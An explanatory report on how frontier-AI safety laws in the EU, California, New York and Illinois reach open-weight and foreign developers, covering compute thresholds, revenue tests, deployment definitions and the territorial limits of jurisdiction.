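# How AI safety laws apply to open-source and foreign developers

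## Why published model weights are hard to regulate by territory

AI safety laws apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They usually require a company to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, to explain to the public or a regulator how it manages that risk, and to report serious incidents. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws.

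For each of these governments, many of the companies that build powerful models are based abroad. Some of those companies also publish their models as files that anyone can download. The developer, the computer running the model and the person using it may then be in three different countries, and the developer may not know that the computer or the user exists. What a law can do about this depends partly on what the developer has published.

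### Weights, training and copies

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model. Software runs enormous amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted during training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

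Regulators measure the scale of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Training a model with one billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. With a thousand times as many weights and the same data, the total is about 10^26, the threshold in the three state laws. Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, but the file doesn't record D, so an outsider has to estimate the compute or rely on the developer's figure.

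Training a model from scratch is expensive, but changing a finished one is not. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new data, perhaps to make it better at legal work or at Korean. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, with its own weights, on the outputs of a stronger one. A paying customer can collect those outputs over the internet, so some of the stronger model's abilities can reach another country without anyone transferring its weights.

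With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send prompts through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). The developer can keep logs, refuse requests, close an account, block a whole country or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and has none of these controls over a person who runs a copy on their own machine.

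Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that publishing model weights has "no undo button". Anyone can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely, and users can bypass the built-in safeguards with little effort by fine-tuning the model or jailbreaking it (finding ways to make it ignore its safeguards). Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

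A developer can try to keep some control through the licence, the legal terms attached to the download, but licences are weak tools for this. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. The licence does affect whether a model counts as open-source. In the usual sense, an open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence also lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it, and many releases that developers call "open" do not meet that definition. A recent example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, when it was within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures. Anyone can download the files, but the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate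 a separate agreement with Moonshot, so whether Kimi K3 is open-source as well as open-weight depends on the definition used.

### From a training run to a prompt in New York

Suppose a laboratory in country A trains a large model. As the developer, the laboratory chose the data, paid for the computing and ran any safety tests before release, and it holds the records of all three.

The laboratory uploads the weights to a repository that a company in country B operates. As a host, the repository stores the files and sends them to anyone who requests them, but it had no part in making them. Hugging Face, the best-known real repository, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so its staff cannot know each one well.

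All three state laws define "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for modification or copying, which fits posting its weights for download. The European Commission likewise treats a download as one way of placing a model on the EU market, alongside APIs and cloud services. Publishing weights therefore meets these definitions even if the developer never runs the model for customers.

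A firm in country C now downloads a copy and fine-tunes it on insurance claims. This makes the firm a downstream modifier. There are two models in the world where there was one, and the laboratory has never seen the second. The firm builds a claims assistant on its version and sells it to insurers, so it is also the deployer in the everyday sense, the business that puts a running model in front of users. (The state laws use the verb more broadly, as the upload showed.)

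The firm does not own enough computers, so it rents them from a cloud company, which loads the modified weights and runs them. The cloud company is also a host, and it has more power than the repository. It can stop the claims assistant by shutting down the machines, at least until the firm finds another supplier, whereas the assistant keeps working if the repository deletes its copy.

Finally, a user in New York types a prompt. The model computes a reply in the cloud company's data centre, and the user sees it a second or two later. If the reply helps the user cause serious harm, both the user and the harm are in New York. The laboratory that trained the model is in country A and does not know that the exchange took place.

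If the laboratory had offered only hosted access, one company would have been the developer, host and deployer. A regulator in New York would have known which company to contact, and that company could have closed the account the same day. Publishing the weights splits these roles among companies in different places, which is awkward for the state laws because they place their main duties on the developer. The developer is best able to test a model before release, but afterwards it is often the furthest from the harm and the least able to intervene. The cloud company can intervene, but it did not train the model and may know very little about it.

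### Making a rule, hearing a case and compelling compliance

Lawyers divide a government's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers. A single event can fall within one of them and outside the others.

Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make a rule for someone's conduct. New York's legislature used this power when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Act's scope clause, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers frontier models with some connection to the state. If the insurance assistant's underlying model has that connection and the laboratory meets the Act's other tests, the laboratory has duties under New York law even though it is in country A.

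Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against a particular party. New York's attorney general has to sue to recover a penalty under the RAISE Act, and an American court can decide such a suit only if the defendant has a sufficient link to the state. The laboratory could argue that it only put a file on a server in country B and never directed anything at New York. It might win that argument even if the Act covers the model. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can impose a fine without suing first, and the developer can challenge the fine in court afterwards.

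Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, such as by seizing money, searching an office or shutting down a service. It is by far the most territorial of the three kinds of jurisdiction. New York officials cannot empty a bank account in country A, and courts there will not normally collect another government's fines.

The basic ground for making rules is the territorial principle, under which a government may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. In the example, several governments have a claim at once. Country A may regulate the training, country B the repository and country C the fine-tuning. New York may regulate what the user and businesses do there. Nobody seriously disputes these claims, but New York's clearest claim is over the user, while the safety law's duties mostly concern decisions made in country A months earlier.

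The effects principle fills part of that gap by allowing a government to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. An American appeals court gave the classic statement of the principle in 1945, in an antitrust case against the aluminium producer Alcoa. Foreign companies had agreed outside the United States to limit their production. The court held that American law covered such agreements if the companies meant to affect imports into the United States and did affect them.

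The principle that a country may regulate foreign conduct with effects in its territory is hard to apply to open weights. A cartel chooses its markets, but a laboratory that publishes weights makes them available in every country with internet access. If any effect were enough, every government could regulate every open-weight developer, and a small laboratory might have duties under dozens of laws it had never heard of. Lawyers therefore usually want the effect to be substantial and foreseeable, and they disagree about whether the developer must also have targeted the country's market. A laboratory that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers clearly meets any version of this test, but it is harder to decide whether one that only publishes weights does.

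An older case shows how a state's law can validly apply to someone the state cannot punish. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had not broken international law, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish vessel. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the distinction between applying a law and enforcing it abroad remains. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight home, Turkish law would still have applied to the officer, but Turkey could not have enforced it.

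An AI developer abroad is in much the same position. Its duty under a foreign law remains even if nobody can collect the fine today. The duty may become enforceable when the developer opens an office, raises money, or signs up customers in that jurisdiction. Open-weight companies often have such customers. Sharma notes that Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out, and a company with a business like that may have foreign income and contracts to protect.

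Besides the problem of distance, published weights are hard to recall. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it can request that a developer withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a hosted model can comply by switching it off. The publisher of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but the copies in country C will go on working, even if the publisher is cooperative and has its headquarters in Brussels.

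### The laws and their dates

The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028.

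In the United States, California's law came first. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the New York and Illinois laws as quite similar to it, though both require faster incident reporting and Illinois also requires annual outside audits. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its heaviest duties take effect a year after the law itself.

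| Law | Key dates | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose model rules) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, plus safety duties for the most capable |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | A general AI law with safety duties for the largest models and a local agent for some foreign firms |
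| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Duties close to California's, with registration and 72-hour incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties close to California's, with registration and a yearly independent audit |

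## Which models and developers the laws cover

A developer's duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws depend on how much computing went into its models and how much revenue its corporate group took in last year. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has no duties, whatever its revenue. A company with a model above the threshold has a few duties, and many more if its revenue is also high. The EU sets lower compute thresholds and has no revenue test, but the European Commission can apply its rules to a model below a threshold or exempt one above it.

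### The shared American definitions

The state laws define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In AGORA's copy of the California statute, a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations (calculations on whole numbers) also count, a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching to them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition.

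The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained.

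A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model, and in California and New York it only has to intend to use that much computing power. It can therefore have legal duties before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | Differences between the states |
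|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, a way to contact the developer) | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours in all three if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
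| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk, with a yearly review | Large frontier developers | From 2028 in Illinois |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Illinois requires a machine-readable format |
| Summaries to the state of risks from the developer's own internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois officials must agree to any other schedule |
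| Registration, with ownership and contact details and a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois, none in California |
| Independent audit every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois only, from 2028 |

The duties on smaller frontier developers are light. Most companies that release a model already publish a "model card" describing it, and a card with the required information satisfies the transparency requirement. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would break the law without facing those fines.

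Under Illinois's statute, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. METR reads this as a check on procedure that does not determine whether the models are safe. That reading fits the text better than some broader summaries, such as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations".

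Only New York exempts universities doing academic research. The amended act limits the exemption to accredited institutions in New York State, so a university in Beijing that trained a frontier model could not use it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, however, presents the exemption as covering accredited institutions in general.

### A small laboratory and a conglomerate

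An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, directly or through other companies. For example, an independent start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $60 million a year is a frontier developer, and only the first three duties in the table apply to it.

The other is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Alibaba takes in more than $100 billion a year, mostly from online shopping, and under the affiliate rule all of that counts towards the laboratory's total. The revenue need not come from AI or from the United States. The subsidiary is therefore a large frontier developer and must publish a framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. Without the affiliate rule, a rich parent company could avoid most of the duties by putting its laboratory in a separate company with little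 income.

The rule combines revenue across a group but does not combine training compute across models. A group can be a frontier developer only if at least one of its models passes 10^26 operations on its own.

Minority investments are harder to classify. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, although later funding rounds may have reduced that share. None of the three statutes defines control, and whether a holding of that size amounts to it would depend on voting rights and shareholder agreements. If Alibaba did control Moonshot, Moonshot would be a large frontier developer from the day it began training a frontier model. Otherwise, Moonshot would qualify only if its own group had more than $500 million in revenue.

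A developer's status can also change from year to year. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 moves into the upper tier in 2028. Illinois then gives it 90 days before the audit duty begins.

### The two European thresholds

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, which are hard for a developer to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a working test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold after concluding that its examples of models below 10^23 were research projects by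 universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

The test is only an indicator, and the Commission gives examples of models that pass it but are still outside the rules, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

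The safety duties begin at a higher level. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Crowell & Moring mistakenly give 10^25 as the threshold for regulating general-purpose models at all. The developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may still have documentation and copyright duties.

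The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model does not present systemic risks despite the compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it can designate that model too. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A separate test applies to companies that modify another developer's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* puts the threshold for that test at a third of the original model's training compute.

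### Where Chinese open-weight models fall

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, shows roughly where a published model falls relative to a compute threshold. For each weight and each token, training takes about two operations to run the token through the model and about four to calculate how the weight should change, which gives the six.

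The active weights (N) can be far fewer than the weights in the file. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has about one trillion weights, but it has a "mixture-of-experts" design. The weights are in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so about 32 billion weights are active at a time. Moonshot reported training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

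6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2's estimated training compute is about thirty times the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, but less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold and only 3% of the threshold in the three states. The estimate depends heavily on N. Using all one trillion weights would give 9.3 × 10^25 and make Kimi K2 appear to be almost a frontier model.

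Other well-known Chinese open-weight models come out at a similar level when the same formula is applied to their developers' published figures.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
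| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |

Under the cumulative rule, the compute for Kimi K2.5 includes both the training of the Kimi K2 base model and Moonshot's further training of it on about 15 trillion more tokens. All four figures are probably too low, because they leave out most of the reinforcement learning done after the main training run. Even so, reinforcement learning would have to use many times as much compute as the rest of the training for any of these models to reach 10^26.

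The training compute of the leading Chinese models of late 2026 is unknown, because no token count has been confirmed for Kimi K3 or its main rivals. The formula can only show what it would take to cross each threshold. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens would reach the EU's safety threshold of 10^25 operations with about 33 billion active weights, and the American threshold of 10^26 with about 330 billion. A larger successor to Kimi K2 could easily pass the EU threshold and still be well short of the American one.

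If a strong foreign model falls short of the 10^26 compute threshold, the state laws have no other way to cover it. Its developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained another model above the threshold. Otherwise, it does not have to provide a transparency report or report catastrophic incidents. Alibaba's revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. Officials in the three states also cannot designate a model based on its capabilities, as the Commission can.

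California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in the act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and more legislation might then be needed. An earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but its sponsors removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

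### Who can check a foreign developer's compute

The European guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's architecture, as in the calculations above. The other uses the hardware: the number of chips, how long they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

An outsider who knows how many operations and how much chip time a training run used can compare the two figures. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. Dividing the model's 3.3 × 10^24 training operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible for a large training run, so the figures are consistent. But both came from DeepSeek, and a developer that wanted to mislead regulators could make its figures agree.

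Many models are far enough from a compute threshold that uncertainty in the estimate does not matter. If a model's weights are published, only the number of training tokens is in doubt, and doubling that number only doubles the estimate. Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2 on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over thirty times the number it reported. An outsider's estimate is much less useful for a model near a threshold, or for a model of undisclosed size that is available only through hosted access.

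The Commission can resolve doubtful cases more easily than the states can. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission and supply evidence that the model met the threshold, and the Commission can designate the model if the developer doesn't come forward. California doesn't similarly require developers that pass 10^26 operations to send it their compute figures.

New York and Illinois require registration, but their statutes list only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask registered developers for their training compute. That would help little with a developer that had decided it was below the threshold, because it would not register. The Illinois audit has the same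 weakness, since only companies that accept that they are large frontier developers will hire an auditor.

Employees could also be a source of information, since an engineer who worked on a training run would know roughly how much computing it used. California and Illinois protect staff who report violations, but METR notes that California's protections cover employees based in California. An engineer in Hangzhou would take a much greater risk by reporting.

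### How New York came to use California's definitions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, set a different test. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and have a compute cost above $100 million. The duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, regardless of its revenue.

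"Compute cost" meant the price of the final training run at average published American cloud rates. A Chinese laboratory with cheap electricity and its own chips would therefore still have had to calculate its cost at American prices. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the two conditions covered much the same models. As chips improved, the two conditions would have covered increasingly different models, because a better chip lowers the price of a training run without changing the number of operations.

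The original act's distillation clause also counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained on the outputs of a larger frontier model, had similar capabilities, and cost more than $5 million in compute. That threshold was low enough to cover a distilled model that cost as much to train as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million in rented compute.

Foreign developers gained only limited relief when New York dropped this clause. Under it, a small laboratory that distilled one model for $6 million would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because it had not spent the $100 million needed to count as a large developer. The clause mattered mainly for companies already spending heavily on frontier models, because it extended their duties to the cheaper models they distilled from those models. To enforce it against a foreign company, New York would also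 have had to prove whose outputs the company had trained on.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) describes the signed text and the changes then expected, including the move to a revenue test. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the whole article with text that uses California's definitions and has no distillation clause. Some legal summaries written between the two signings are unreliable. Eden's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the new $500 million revenue test alongside the old distillation clause, although neither version contains both.

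Morrison Foerster describe the amendment as narrowing the class of large developers, and it does exclude a start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it has many customers. But it can also add subsidiaries of conglomerates. If a subsidiary of a rich group trains its first model above 10^26 operations for $90 million, it is a large frontier developer under the new test, though the model would have cost too little to count under the old one. The amendment also created the lower tier, so frontier developers with little revenue now have some duties in New York, where the original act gave them none.

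A distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself. It has its own weights, so the most natural reading is that the total excludes the computing used to train the stronger model. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment by legal scholars on a report commissioned by California, lists distillation and more efficient training methods among developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. Both let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations.

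### More models above the line

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that falling costs and continued investment would bring more developers within the law. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm does not name the analysts or explain their method, so these figures are rough. If they are close, many of the "frontier" models of 2030 will be well behind the best ones. The revenue test would reduce the effect, since a small company that exceeded the threshold would have only the lighter duties.

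Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The statute requires it to consider the views of the open-source community, along with those of academics, industry and government. The department invited comments until 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

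The department also has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but outsiders struggle to check it. Outsiders can test a published model's abilities, but nobody knows those abilities for certain until the model exists. Combining a compute threshold with a power to add unusually capable models would be closer to the EU's approach but harder for a developer to predict.

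The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft of the California bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report. New York's oversight office and Illinois's emergency management agency can also recommend updates in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. If California's legislature changes its threshold first, the three states will no longer share a definition, and a foreign developer could be covered in one state but not the others. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contained the 10^25 figure.

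## What connects a developer to California, New York or Illinois

If a foreign company counts as a large frontier developer in all three states, its connection to each state determines whether it must publish a safety framework or send that state incident reports. The three statutes share most of their definitions but treat this connection differently.

### Clauses about the model and clauses about the developer

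| State | Framework, transparency and incident duties | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| California | No place named | None |
| New York | Only for models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | For a large frontier developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in the state |
| Illinois | No place named | Nearly the same wording as New York's |

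In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, neither the definition of a frontier developer nor the duties that depend on it refer to headquarters, data centres or customers.

New York's scope clause is section 1425 of New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) reports that this bill replaced its Assembly twin and became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The clause covers models operating in New York without specifying who developed or deployed them. A model operates wherever a computer is running it, so "operating" doesn't imply a particular operator either. But the duties fall on the developer. If a hospital in Buffalo downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own servers, the model is operating in New York. On the clause's wording, the company that trained it then has duties under the RAISE Act, although it did nothing in the state.

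Law firms tend to paraphrase the clause loosely. Morrison Foerster writes "operated" instead of "operating", which suggests that a business runs the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) goes further and describes the law as applying to developers "who make their models available in New York". That version would exclude the Buffalo example, because the hospital rather than the developer brought the model into the state. It would also exclude a model that a company trained in New York and released only in Europe, which the clause plainly covers. A court might still prefer a narrower reading, but it would have to depart from the clause's wording.

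The registration rules depend on what the developer itself does in the state. Under section 18 of the final Illinois act, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. New York's section 1428 is almost identical. The hospital's use of the model would not trigger either rule, because the developer has done none of those things in the state. Because New York has both kinds of clause, a developer could have to report incidents to the state without having to register there.

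Under both registration sections, developers provide their principal place of business and, separately, the address of each office in the state. Legislators evidently expected some developers to have their headquarters outside the state.

The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. In New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, as in the Illinois act, it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing. Neither act defines a large frontier model. The hospital should not face the penalty, because the section requires the filing only from large frontier developers, although "any person" could include the hospital if read alone.

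### What counts as deploying a model

Under the shared definition, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Uploading weights counts as deployment because anyone who downloads them can do all of these things. Offering a hosted chatbot also counts, though its customers can generally only use the model. The definition does not require payment, and it covers private releases, including a sale to one customer.

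A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Other duties do not depend on deployment. A large frontier developer that lets only its own staff use its model must still have a framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

In California and New York, giving others access to a model doesn't count as deploying it if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The Illinois General Assembly added research to these purposes. A developer can therefore send a model's weights to an outside testing company before release without deploying the model.

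The exception applies only to work on the frontier model itself. It covers a university team studying how the model refuses dangerous requests, but not a team using the model to study proteins. An ordinary public upload probably doesn't qualify, even if the download page describes it as a research release, because anyone can take the files for any purpose.

Releases to approved researchers are harder to classify. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. That model was far too small to be a frontier model. If a developer released a frontier model on the same terms, mainly to people who wanted to study it, the Illinois exception might well apply, and a leak would be the act of whoever posted the weights, not of the developer.

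None of the definitions specifies where deployment happens. This rarely matters for hosted access, because the developer has accounts and paying users in the state. When a developer uploads weights, however, it acts once, at its own offices, and the recipients may be anywhere. If deployment happens wherever someone can download the file, every upload is a deployment in all fifty states. If it happens only at the developer's offices, a foreign laboratory could supply weights to many people in New York without ever deploying a model there. A court could instead look for actual downloads in the state, or for signs that the developer wanted users there, such as a sales team or prices in dollars.

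The choice of repository might matter too. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, so a developer that uploads weights there gives a New York company files it can copy. The state could argue that this alone is deployment in New York. The argument would be strained if the files sat on servers elsewhere and the company only passed them on, but the definition of deployment does not exclude hosts from being third parties.

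### Competing readings of California's law

SB 53 sets no geographic limit, so lawyers have suggested that it applies to developers whose models are available to people in California. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) describes the law as affecting developers that make a frontier model "publicly available to Californians". Alston & Bird's *California Focuses on Large AI Models* (2025) refers to models "made available to users in California".

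Those words are not in SB 53's operative text, but they resemble the wording of AB 2013, an earlier California law on training data. According to the introductory digest of the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation when they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use". The legislature therefore had a local-access test available when it wrote SB 53 and did not use it.

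The access reading is also too narrow in some cases. A developer that sells a model privately to one Californian company has deployed the model without making it publicly available. A San Francisco company that uses its model only internally clearly needs a framework, even though it has given no Californian customer access to the model.

Another possible reading is that California's law applies only to developers that train their models in the state. The definition of a frontier developer gives this reading some support because it depends on training, but it doesn't mention where the training takes place. The reading also produces odd results. OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco but uses a huge data centre in Abilene, Texas. If training happens where the chips are, a company could avoid California's law by renting computers in another state, and the law would miss some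 of the developers legislators most obviously had in mind. If training happens where the engineers work, the test works better for Californian companies but still leaves out a foreign laboratory with millions of Californian subscribers. Training in California is probably enough to connect a developer to the state, but nothing in the text requires it.

Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, takes the silence more literally and correctly notes that SB 53 has no express limit to California-based developers. Gluck's overview adds that the law was "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", which is easy to misunderstand. The phrase goes back to Governor Gavin Newsom's signing message, which said California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted in Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier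 AI Models* (2025). Newsom was hoping that other governments would copy the law, so his message is poor evidence that the law itself governs companies in other places. The message also came from the governor, not the legislature that wrote the law.

Baker Botts also sees no express limit in SB 53, and expects California to apply it to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it applies other laws to businesses with sufficient contacts there. That is a sensible forecast of what the state will try to do, but a court would still need a legal reason to limit the law to those companies, and the most likely reason comes from outside SB 53.

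### The presumption against extraterritorial application

California courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state, unless the statute clearly expresses a different intention or a court can reasonably infer one from the statute's purpose, subject or history.

The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2011. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona taught customers to use Oracle's software, sometimes in California and more often elsewhere. The court held that California's overtime rules covered the full days they worked in California. It refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to their overtime in other states, even though Oracle had probably decided at its California headquarters not to pay it. The illegal act was failing to pay for particular work, rather than adopting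 a mistaken pay policy, and the instructors had done that work outside California.

Under *Sullivan*, the relevant conduct is the conduct that breaks the law. A developer breaks SB 53's transparency rule by deploying a model without publishing a report. When the people receiving the model are in California, at least part of that conduct happens there, so the presumption should not protect a foreign laboratory with Californian customers. A laboratory seems unlikely to succeed by arguing that its failure to publish was an omission at its head office abroad, where it runs its website, because that argument would exempt almost every foreign company from the law, however large its Californian business.

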